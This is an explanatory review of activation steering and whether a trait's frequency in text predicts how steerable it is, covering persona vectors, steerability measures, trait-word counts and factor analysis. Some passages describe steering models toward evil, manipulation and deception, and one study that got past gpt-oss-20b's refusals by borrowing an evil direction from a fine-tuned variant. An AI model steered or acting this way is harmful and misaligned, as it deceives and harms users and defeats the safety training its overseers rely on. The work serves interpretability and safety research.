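# Does the prevalence of a disposition in text predict how well it can be steered in language models?

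## What it means to steer a disposition

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal computations while it writes. Researchers have used it to make models more sycophantic, more altruistic, funnier or ruder without retraining them. A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Steering works well for some dispositions and badly for others, and why the results vary so much is an open question. One possible explanation is that traits people often write about in the model's training text may be easier to strengthen or weaken than traits they rarely mention.

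If prevalence in text governs steering, cruelty should be easier to steer than corrigibility, the AI safety term for a disposition to accept correction, up to and including shutdown. Cruelty fills novels, news reports and comment threads, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes an "evil" persona as "shallow and ubiquitous online". By contrast, "corrigible" is a real but rarely used word, according to Merriam-Webster's *The Opposite of 'Incorrigible'*. A rare word doesn't prove a rare behaviour, since a story can show someone taking correction gracefully without naming the trait, and prevalence is itself hard to count.

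### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that several steering studies use), and each layer revises it using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers at each token and layer are the model's activations.

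A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Directions in that space can correspond to meanings. In an older technique that gave each word a single list of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence that sentiment, truthfulness and some other recognisable properties also correspond to directions in the activations of modern models, but calls it "almost certainly false" that all such properties do.

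In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B at this stage the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then rambles on about an executive order, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The prevalence of a disposition in text mostly describes the pretraining data, but most steering experiments use post-trained models, so their results also depend on what post-training has added or suppressed.

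### The persona-vector recipe

In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Persona Vectors*, which describes an automated method for finding the direction that corresponds to a trait. They demonstrated it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and many later studies use it with small changes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applied it to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B and is a convenient worked example.

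The method starts with the trait's name and a short description in ordinary language. For altruism, Sun and Zhang described responses that emphasise "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker". The next step is to write opposed prompts, some calling for the trait and others for its opposite or absence. A strong language model usually writes these. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for instance, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write a one-sentence description of each trait, five opposed pairs of instructions and a scoring rubric.

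The model under study then answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. Sun and Zhang combined each of 50 moral dilemmas, on matters like charitable giving and helping coworkers, with five altruistic and five self-interested instructions, for 500 combinations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the protocol of Chen and colleagues, using 20 questions and five phrasings.

A model instructed to be selfish may still give generous advice, which would distort the comparison. So a second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and often for coherence too. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in keeping only answers that score at least 50 for both trait and coherence. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.

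For each surviving answer, the researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over the answer's tokens, which leaves a single list of numbers per answer. The trait direction is the average of these lists over the answers that show the trait, minus the average over the answers that don't:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

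Here $S^+$ is the set of answers with the trait, $S^-$ is the set without it, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ is the averaged activations of answer $i$ at layer $\ell$. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so most of what they share, such as topic and grammar, cancels in the subtraction, ideally leaving only the trait.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction back into the activations at every step of writing:

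$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The multiple $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The trait direction would be (2, −1), and steering an activation of (0, 4) with a coefficient of 0.5 would move it to (1, 3.5). A negative coefficient steers against the trait. The effect varies by layer, so researchers generally try several layers and keep the one where it is strongest. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives layer 20 for nearly all traits in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B.

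Lambert describes steering a model with a direction for evil. At a coefficient of 0.5 the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it includes manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 the output is extreme and apparently enthusiastic. Sun and Zhang steered altruism in the dictator game, where a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Their unsteered model gave $15 on average, and at a coefficient of 3 it gave up to $55.

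### Four meanings of "controllable"

A researcher who calls a trait controllable may mean that the method yields a steering direction, that steering shifts average behaviour, that it shifts behaviour on nearly every input, or that it shifts behaviour without unwanted side effects. Studies that seem to disagree are sometimes measuring different outcomes.

Even getting a direction can fail. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left the set $S^+$ empty and the formula undefined. The researchers then extracted a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the same model, one without those scruples, and added it to the original. The average evil score peaked at about 62 out of 100. So the original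 model could respond to an evil direction after all, and refusals had blocked only the recipe. (Zeng and colleagues ran no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to evil.)

A disposition is usually called "controllable" if steering changes its average score. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 67 behaviours and tested whether steering with each one shifted that behaviour's score significantly in the expected direction. It did for 52 behaviours in each of two Gemma models and for 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random directions barely changed any score. Zeng and colleagues instead counted a trait as steerable if its score started below 70 out of 100 and rose by at least ten points. By that standard, 28 of their 53 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b.

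Most of the traits that fell short of Zeng's threshold already scored near the top of the scale before steering. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, started at 70 or more, and their average gain was under four points in both models. A trait that starts at 95 has only five points of headroom, however good its direction, so a small gain is weak evidence of a bad direction unless the starting score was low.

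Averages also hide individual inputs on which steering pushes the model the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and looked at each question separately. Steering backfired on some questions for every behaviour, and on almost half the questions for several behaviours. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the trait-matching answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of a disposition, and steering may behave differently on open-ended answers. Still, a direction that backfires on almost half the inputs gives little control, whatever its average effect. Braun found that such failures can be partly predicted from how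 well the training examples agree in direction.

In the most demanding sense, steering a disposition means changing the trait and nothing else, which rarely happens. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and found a mean coherence score of 49, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead. They used steering coefficients as high as 20, and the strongest settings probably lowered that average, but *Steering at the Source* also reports a consistent trade-off between trait strength and coherence.

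Steering one trait can also change others. Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine. One simple source of such effects is entanglement, where two trait directions overlap, so steering along one partly steers along the other. Overlap can't fully explain the side effects, because it is symmetric and they often aren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

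### Steerability as a slope

To compare traits, one needs a number. Tan and colleagues proposed the slope of a straight line through the behaviour scores at several coefficients, and called it steerability. Suppose a judge gives a model's answers an average of 20 for kindness without steering, 35 at a coefficient of 1 and 50 at a coefficient of 2. Each unit of steering adds 15 points, so the steerability is 15 points per unit. Where the scores don't fall exactly on a line, the least-squares formula gives the best fit:

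$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)\, s_k}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2} = \frac{(-1)(20) + (0)(35) + (1)(50)}{1 + 0 + 1} = 15$$

where $s_k$ is the score at coefficient $\alpha_k$ and $\bar\alpha$ is the average coefficient, here 1.

The same slope of 15 could come from two prompts with very different responses to steering. If one prompt scores 10, 50 and 90 at the three coefficients and the other scores 30, 20 and 10, the averages are again 20, 35 and 50. But the slopes are 40 and −10, so steering makes the model less kind on the second prompt. This is why Ong and colleagues fit a line for each prompt before averaging. The mean slope shows how much behaviour changes on average, and the spread of slopes shows how consistent the change is across prompts.

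A slope also holds only over a range of coefficients. Bas and Novak found that trait scores typically rise at small coefficients, peak, and then fall as the text degrades. If the kindness score in the example fell to 30 at a coefficient of 3, including that point would cut the fitted slope from 15 to 4.5, even though the scores at smaller coefficients were unchanged. Two studies of the same trait can therefore report very different steerability because one tested larger coefficients.

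Traits are also hard to compare with one another, because a coefficient of 1 is a bigger push along a longer vector, and some traits tolerate bigger pushes than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues deal with the first problem by scaling every push to the typical size of the model's activations. Ong and colleagues warn that even then raw slopes aren't directly comparable across behaviours, so they multiply each slope by the width of the range over which the text stays intact. A trait with a slope of 15 and a usable range of 2 can move 30 points, while one with a slope of 10 and a range of 4 can move 40, so the trait with the lower slope ranks higher on this measure. Any comparison of steerability with prevalence therefore has to specify which measure of steerability it uses.

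A steep slope in the judge's ratings may reflect a change in what the model says more than in what it does. When Sun and Zhang raised the altruism coefficient from 0 to 5 in a game about making amends, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the amount offered rose by only half. Steering with a forgiveness direction in a trust game made the model's words more forgiving but its choices less so.

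### The hypothesis in two links

The idea that prevalence predicts steerability combines two claims. The first is that the more often a trait is named, described or acted out in training text, the more coherent its direction inside the model. A direction is coherent when different examples of the trait shift the activations in much the same way and are clearly separated from examples without it. The second claim is that a more coherent direction gives a steeper and more reliable slope.

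A common trait might have no single direction because its name covers several behaviours, as "cruel" covers both mockery and torture. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for the behaviours they could not steer. A rare trait might still have a good direction because of related traits that are common, as corrigibility might because of obedience or deference. A set of questions about corrigibility was among the more steerable ones in Tan's study, which gives some support to this second possibility.

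Adding a direction can fail to change a model's behaviour because the behaviour has little room to change, or because post-training blocks the change. After Zeng and colleagues added the evil direction to gpt-oss-20b, some refusals survived. They appeared in the model's written reasoning, which moved toward harmful content and then returned to what its safety policy allowed. The behaviour did not always follow, even though evil is among the most common traits in text and the direction demonstrably worked.

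A correlation between prevalence and steerability would not establish the links either, since common traits may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order in which trait directions emerge during pretraining to both how prevalent and how behaviourally simple each trait is, and they describe evil as both prevalent and simple.

There is good evidence that text about a disposition can change a model's default behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI systems. On questions that matched the added documents, extra text about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, and extra text about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. But the experiment measured unsteered models, so it tests neither link. It even suggests that prevalence could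 make a trait harder to steer upward, because if enough text about the trait makes it a model's default, steering has less room to increase it.

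## The lexical hypothesis and how trait language is counted

Testing the first link requires a measure of how common a trait is in text. Psychologists have been counting trait words since the nineteenth century. Many of them think the vocabulary for character shows which differences between people matter most, so they collect the words, group them by meaning and look at how often people use them. Researchers can use the same lists and methods to measure prevalence in a model's training data, but they will also face some problems that psychologists have never solved.

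### From a thesaurus to a hypothesis

Francis Galton searched Roget's *Thesaurus* in the 1880s and estimated that it held a thousand words for character. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged Webster's dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They considered only about a quarter of these suitable as names of personality traits. Condon and McDougald (2022) point out in *Frequency of use metrics for American English person descriptors* that the full list also contains occupations, physical attributes and nouns for types of people, such as "martyr", "slob" and "clown".

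Researchers collect such words because of the lexical hypothesis, which in its simplest form is that the attributes people in a society find important become part of their language. In *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages*, Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020) credit this form to Ludwig Klages in 1926. Knowing who is honest or violent helps people decide how to deal with one another, so they need words for these traits. Lewis Goldberg, a co-author of that paper, and Gerard Saucier extended the idea by proposing that the more important an attribute is, the more languages should have a word for it, the more near-synonyms that word should have, and the more often people should use it.

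The lexical hypothesis is that a trait's importance to people affects how much they write about it, and it is not about language models. The steering hypothesis is that the amount of text about a trait affects the direction for that trait inside a model. This could be true even if the lexical hypothesis were false, because a model learns from whatever text exists, whether or not the amount reflects importance. But if the lexical hypothesis is right, training text should cover the traits people care about fairly well, and an important trait that is rare in text would be an exception that needs explaining.

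### Do important traits get more words and more use?

Saucier and two colleagues had earlier searched dictionaries of 12 languages, including Hopi, Fijian and Inuktitut, whose speakers lived far apart and fairly independently of national and global culture. They found 28 English words that appeared in the translations for all 12. Wood and colleagues class ten of these as conventional traits or as emotions that people also use to describe character. The ten include "good", "stupid", "jealous" and "disobedient".

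Exact matching misses a concept if one dictionary translates it as "smart" and another as "intelligent". Wood and colleagues therefore matched dictionary entries to 100 clusters of near-synonyms. They also added a thirteenth language, Tsimane, and found nine of the 100 concepts in all 13 languages and six more in 12. Differences in dictionary coverage may partly explain why so few appeared in all 13. The Afar dictionary has 3,455 entries that describe people, while the main Kuna dictionary has 306. In the earlier search, hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure were each missing from one dictionary, though speakers of those languages presumably experience them.

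Evidence for the claims about synonyms and frequency is weaker. In *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (2015), Dustin Wood had Americans rate the importance of 498 attributes, each named by a common English word for describing people. According to a summary by Joshua Wood and colleagues, the words for more important attributes had no more synonyms than the others, and people didn't use them more often. These words did correlate more strongly with other trait words, which Saucier and Goldberg had also predicted.

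A year earlier, Leising, Scharloth and colleagues (2014), in *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, had found that people do use more important trait words more often. German participants described people they knew, using 624 adjectives in all, and raters scored each adjective for importance. The pattern held both in these descriptions and in a corpus of almost 500 million words of online text. Dustin Wood, the sole author of the American study, also co-wrote this one, so a difference between research groups can't easily explain the conflict. The studies used different languages and different sets of words, since the Germans volunteered their own adjectives while the Americans judged a ready-made list.

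The age at which children learn a trait word is another possible sign of how much the trait matters to them. In *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, Roivainen found that children tend to learn more frequent trait words earlier, but the correlation is weak, so frequency in text seems to be a rough guide to importance at best.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Most of the research covers only adjectives. Goldberg dropped 232 nouns from an earlier list, and Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, acknowledge that verbs and adverbs also carry information about personality. The restriction matters a lot for sycophancy, because many of the words for it are nouns (toady, bootlicker, yes-man) or verbs (fawn, grovel, suck up). Defenders of adjectives can argue that adjectives exist to describe qualities and that most traits with a noun also have an adjective. That is a fair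 argument if the aim is to find out which traits exist, but it doesn't help in measuring how much text there is about each.

Another objection is that people use trait words to judge others as well as to describe them. Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, repeated the German study with 876 descriptors and 456 raters. Rated importance had a correlation of 0.34 with how favourable a word was, but 0.55 with the square of favourability, which is large for both very good and very bad words. "Honest" and "reliable" ranked near the top for importance and "unathletic" near the bottom. When raters judge importance, they may partly be judging how strongly a word expresses praise or blame. A defender could reply that praise and blame are a large part of what trait words are for, since people need to know whom to trust. The 0.55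 correlation also leaves about 70% of the variation in importance unexplained.

Whether a word is positive or negative also affects counts. In the study by Leistner and colleagues, 56% of the descriptors were negative, but only four of the 15 most common ones were. People seem to have many words for faults and to repeat a few words for virtues, so counting synonyms will favour vices, while counting uses will favour virtues. The frequent use of positive words comes partly from the study's design, because almost two-thirds of the descriptions were of the participants themselves or people they liked.

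Researchers have also deliberately removed strongly evaluative words. *A folk-psychological ranking of personality facets* (Roivainen, 2016) reports that Goldberg cut words that referred to evil behaviour. Evil was one of the first persona vectors, so the older lists are least complete in an area that steering researchers care about.

Finally, traits and words may not match up. *Which personality traits are real?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether traits built from such abstract adjectives are real. Conversely, a real trait may have no adjective. English has no everyday one for "behaves well only when someone is checking", though people have surely always noticed the behaviour. (The King James Bible has a noun for it, "eyeservice", which almost nobody uses now.)

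*Personality Trait Descriptors* (Condon, Coughlin and Weston, 2022) gives a version of the usual reply to this objection, which is that differences people can't describe succinctly are presumably less salient. This is circular, because it assumes the hypothesis. The reply is also about differences between people, and for most of the history of English nobody needed a word for a machine that lets its owners switch it off.

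### The list of 2,818 adjectives

Condon and colleagues also built a list of adjectives that is a good starting point for counting. They began with 1,710 adjectives that Goldberg had selected by 1982. Of these, 725 fall outside the 50,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of contemporary American English, often because they have a prefix, as in "unstudious". They restored reasonably frequent words from two other lists, 204 from Warren Norman's 1967 list and 847 from Allport and Odbert's. They then added 57 words missing from all three lists, including "empathetic", "judgmental" and "paranoid".

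Condon and colleagues tested which words people know by writing two multiple-choice questions for each word. Each question gave a definition and six candidate words, and 1,572 American adults without a college degree answered random samples of the questions. The public database lists each word's share of correct answers and its frequency in books that Google has scanned. The two measures can differ because a reader may work out what "unstudious" means without ever having seen it.

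Many of the 2,818 words are rare in ordinary writing. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, searched a million Reddit comments for them and found 1,945, so almost a third never appeared. They also counted uses of 50 adjectives from tests of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that dominate personality research. Words for one dimension, Agreeableness, made up 47% to 59% of these uses in every community they compared.

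### Four measures of prevalence

The prevalence of a trait in a training corpus could mean how often its name appears, how many near-synonyms it has, how often writers apply those words to people, or how often someone acts out the trait without anyone naming it. In symbols:

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{word}} &= \frac{c(w_t)}{N} \\
P_{\text{syn}} &= \text{number of words } w \in S_t \text{ with } c(w) > 0 \\
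P_{\text{person}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w \in S_t} c_{\text{person}}(w) \\
P_{\text{acted}} &= \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} b_t(d)\,\bigl(1 - m_t(d)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $w_t$ is the usual word for trait $t$, $S_t$ is the set containing $w_t$ and its near-synonyms, and the corpus has $N$ tokens in $D$ passages. $c(w)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs, and $c_{\text{person}}(w)$ is the number of those occurrences that describe a person. For each passage $d$, $b_t(d)$ is 1 if someone in it displays the trait and 0 otherwise, and $m_t(d)$ is 1 if the passage names the trait and 0 otherwise.

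A plain word count is the easiest measure to get, but also the easiest to misread, because many trait words have other senses. "Kind", for example, often appears in phrases like "a kind of". To deal with this, Vukojević, Butković and colleagues (2022), in *From 'kind' to 'I'm a kind dude'*, counted 706 adjectives in 14 million sentences from Reddit, first alone and then in longer phrases.

Roivainen counted phrases that apply a trait to a person. One search looked on the web for clauses like "because he is a kind person" with each of 295 adjectives. Another looked in Google's scanned books for phrases like "very kind person", where "very" screens out legal expressions such as "rational person". The web search returned 1,214 hits in all. The 40 most popular adjectives accounted for 765 of them, and 89 adjectives had none. Roivainen then added up the hits for Goldberg's clusters of near-synonyms.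 Five of the clusters show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Cluster | Most-used word (web hits) | Words in cluster | Web hits, all words | Frequency in books (% × 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | honest (65) | 4 | 115 | 7.2 |
| Empathy | kind (69) | 5 | 91 | 10.9 |
| Intelligence | intelligent (60) | 3 | 81 | 14.4 |
| Rudeness | rude (19) | 6 | 32 | 0.7 |
| Co-operation | peaceful (11) | 7 | 30 | 6.5 |

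Co-operation and rudeness have the most words and the fewest web hits. Intelligence has the fewest words but the highest frequency in books. Rudeness has about a third of empathy's web hits but only a fifteenth of its frequency in books, perhaps because people complain about rudeness online more than authors discuss it. These five clusters make the contrast between word count and frequency look sharper than a random five would, and the number of words in each depends on which words Goldberg pruned. Small gaps, such as the four-hit lead of "kind" over "honest", also mean little.

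Even the choice of noun changes the ranking. Condon and McDougald paired 18,240 descriptors with "person", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". In books, counts with "man" and "woman" had a correlation of 0.96, but "person" had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.37 with those two. Much of this comes from words like "young" and "pregnant", which aren't traits, but the researchers still advise using an index that averages over several nouns. (On the website of PIE Lab, which hosts the book frequencies, the code for the table copies the "boy" scores into the "girl" column, so that column is best ignored.)

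Behaviour that a passage shows but doesn't name is the hardest to count, because a person or a model has to read the passage to identify it. A language model could do this, but even a low false-positive rate inflates the estimate when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one passage in 10,000 shows a character accepting shutdown, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million passages it would find 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so the estimated prevalence would be roughly 100 times too high.

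The measures may also matter at different stages of steering. The persona-vector recipe starts from a trait's name and a short description, so the instruction may not work as intended if the name is rare in the model's training text. To produce good examples of the trait, the model must also have learned what the behaviour looks like, which it could do from scenes that never use the word. If so, a better description can fix the problem of a rare name, but rare behaviour is a more serious problem.

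### Counting in trillions of tokens

Reading an entire pretraining corpus for every query would be far too slow, so one solution is to store the counts in advance. Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* provides counts from a trillion-word sample of the web for the most frequent words (about 333,000) and two-word phrases (about 250,000). It omits rarer words and phrases, which matter most for rare traits.

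Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, can count a phrase of any length. It relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Take the six-word text "be kind be cruel be kind". Sorted alphabetically, the stretches of text that start at each word are:

1. be cruel be kind
2. be kind
3. be kind be cruel be kind
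4. cruel be kind
5. kind
6. kind be cruel be kind

The entries that start with "be kind" sit together, in places 2 and 3, so the phrase occurs twice. The program only has to find the first and last matching places, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list. With five trillion positions, finding each place takes about 43 halvings.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Yanai Elazar and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tools for examining whole corpora. It combines counting with a search index that returns the matching documents, so a researcher can check whether "kind" meant "considerate" or "type". It also checks for duplicates, which can inflate a count if many sites have copied the same page.

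Both tools match text, not meaning. A search for "cruel" counts "he was never cruel" and "a cruel twist of fate" but misses a scene in which a boy pulls the wings off a fly. The tools also need access to the corpus, and as Cutler and Condon note, developers often name their sources without making the text available. The developers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the models in most of the steering studies described so far, have not released their pretraining data. Anyone who compares prevalence with steerability in those models has to measure prevalence in a public corpus and assume that it resembles the pretraining data.

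### Kind, cruel, sycophantic, corrigible

In Roivainen's figures for books, "very kind person" accounts for about seven in every billion three-word sequences. "Cruel" isn't among the 40 most popular adjectives in the web search, so if it was on the list of 295, it had at most eight hits, compared with 69 for "kind". This is probably due more to the wording of the search than to how often people write about cruelty, since they write a great deal about cruel acts but seldom explain someone's conduct by writing "because he is a cruel person".

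Sycophancy has many names, some very rare. *Lickspittle*, a synonym for "sycophant", is used less than once per ten million words, according to the Oxford English Dictionary figure cited in the Wordorigins entry *lickspittle* (2021). A trillion words could still contain tens of thousands of uses, so a model may have seen the word many times even though readers almost never do.

Trait words also change in frequency over time. *Generational Changes in Personality* (Roivainen, 2018) found such changes in individual adjectives between 1900 and 2002, and the frequency of "sycophantic" may be changing now. Of the four recent examples in Merriam-Webster's *Sycophantic* entry, all from May 2026, three describe AI systems. A count in recent web text would therefore partly measure commentary on chatbots, and most of that commentary didn't exist when developers trained the older models. Flattery is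 also much more common than the words for it. It appears in cover letters, fan mail, book dedications and novels about royal courts, and a clerk who tells his manager that a terrible plan is brilliant is being sycophantic whether or not the author uses the word.

A count of the word "corrigible" would be low and would also measure the wrong thing. Merriam-Webster defines it as "capable of being set right" and gives a defect and some lapses in grammar as examples, not a person. "Docile", "compliant" and "obedient" are more familiar but mean something slightly different. Yet people in text accept correction all the time, as when a programmer makes the change a reviewer asked for or a student thanks a teacher and rewrites the essay. The names of the four traits, from most to least common, are probably kind, cruel, sycophantic and corrigible. If we counted behaviour instead, flattery could well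 come ahead of cruelty, and accepting correction might come ahead of both. But corrigibility would be last again if the count included only characters who accept their own shutdown, which has few parallels in human life.

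## What factor analysis of trait words finds in people and in models

Psychologists collected trait words mainly to find out which traits go together. People who rate a friend as kind usually also rate them as generous, so the two words may reflect one underlying difference between people. Factor analysis is the standard method for reducing ratings on hundreds of words to a few such differences. Researchers have looked for the same structure inside language models, and several have found much of it. This suggests that models learn from text how traits are related, but not that they represent common traits better than rare ones.

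### A worked example

Imagine that a few hundred people each rate someone they know on four adjectives, and that the ratings correlate as follows (these are made-up figures):

| | kind | generous | organised | careful | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| generous | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| organised | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
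| careful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The last two columns contain loadings, which measure how strongly each word reflects each factor. If the factors don't correlate with each other, the loadings of two words give the correlation between them:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_{i1}\lambda_{j1} + \lambda_{i2}\lambda_{j2}$$

Here $\lambda_{i1}$ is the loading of word $i$ on factor 1. For "kind" and "generous" the formula gives 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.6. For "kind" and "organised" it gives 0.76 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.76, or about 0.2. A researcher would probably name the factors warmth and orderliness. With four words, two factors don't reduce the number of values, because eight loadings replace six correlations. But 435 adjectives have 94,395 correlations, which two factors would replace with 870 loadings.

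Other loadings fit the same correlations equally well. All four words could load 0.63 on one factor, while "kind" and "generous" load 0.45 on the other and "organised" and "careful" load −0.45. The first would then be a general factor for being a good person, and the second a contrast between warm people and orderly ones. Switching between such solutions is called rotation. The most popular rule for choosing one, varimax, favours solutions in which each loading is either large or close to zero, because their factors are easier to name.

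Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it as finding the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, in order of how much variation they explain. Principal component analysis tries to account for all the variation in each word's ratings, while factor analysis models only the part that words share. In the example, the two factors account for 60% of the variance, and the other 40% is specific to single words or is error. Two principal components would account for 80%. After the same kind of rotation, their loadings would be 0.89 and 0.11, which imply a correlation of 0.8 between "kind" and "generous" instead of the actual 0.6. With hundreds of words, the two methods usually give similar results, and many studies of "factors" actually use principal components.

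Neither method, as researchers normally use it, takes account of averages. If every kindness rating rose by ten points, the correlations and therefore the factors would stay the same.

### Five factors, six or two

The best-known result of this work is the Big Five: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (a tendency to become anxious or upset) and Openness, which some psychologists call Intellect. In 1996, Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg published an influential analysis of 899 sets of ratings on 435 familiar adjectives. Cutler and Condon reproduced it from the original data and found that the five components explain only 22.4% of the variance in the ratings. Some of the five are more robust than others. When Cutler and Condon kept only three components, these were almost identical to Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness, with congruence coefficients of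 0.94 to 0.99 (1 means two sets of loadings match perfectly). Neuroticism and Openness come fourth and fifth, and their prominence depends more on rotation.

The Big Five come from a narrow range of languages. *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory* traces the model to studies in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, whose languages are closely related, and notes that later studies elsewhere often tested only for these five factors. Saucier (2022), in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, now attributes "a good degree of ethnocentric bias" to the Big Five and says they often replicate only partially or weakly.

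The main rival to the Big Five is the six-factor HEXACO model, which adds Honesty-Humility. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* notes that it also defines Agreeableness and Neuroticism differently, so factors with the same name can differ in content between the two models. *Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)* reports that reanalyses have recovered six factors in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. This is a wider base, though still mostly European. There is less evidence on whether HEXACO questionnaires work equally well across cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, found no study that tested whether the original questionnaire measures the same thing in different cultures.

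Even a translated Big Five questionnaire can leave it unclear whether the Big Five model fits a population. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* reports results from Burkina Faso in French and in Mooré, a local language. A standard test of how many components to keep suggested five in the French sample but three or four in the Mooré one. When the researchers extracted five from the Mooré data, each still resembled one of the Big Five, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.95.

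The two-dimensional account comes from research on how people form impressions of others. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues asked people which trait words go together and drew a map from the answers, with one axis running from socially good to bad and the other from intellectually good to bad. Psychologists now usually call these dimensions warmth and competence. Structures with two or three factors generally replicate better across languages than the Big Five do, but the two factors aren't always warmth and competence. Cutler and Condon mention a two-factor solution, also by Saucier and colleagues, with the factors social self-regulation and dynamism. Dynamism is closer to extraversion than to competence.

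### Early searches in language models

In 2022, Cutler and Condon made the first large attempt to recover this structure from language models. They used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. For each of the 435 adjectives, they gave it a sentence about someone's personality that contained the adjective and two blanks. They recorded the list of 1,024 numbers with which the model represented the blanks, then correlated the lists for every pair of adjectives. Adjectives that make similar words likely in the blanks should get similar lists.

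About 75% of the correlations had the same sign as in the human ratings, and only 4.5% had the opposite sign to a statistically significant human correlation. The first three components matched the human ones with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon cite a convention that fair similarity starts at 0.85, so the second and third matches fall short of it. Neuroticism and Openness did not appear as separate components in any of the 18 models they tried.

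Two smaller results are useful warnings. When Cutler and Condon gave a multilingual model the adjectives in English and Spanish together, the largest component separated the two languages, so a model's largest component may have nothing to do with personality. And DeBERTa placed "weariless", which means tireless, closest to "passionless", "dull" and "lethargic". The word is rare, and the model may have relied on its ending. One word proves little, but this is the kind of error to expect if rare names get poorer representations. (People made odd judgments too. Their ratings put "transparent" close to "gossipy".)

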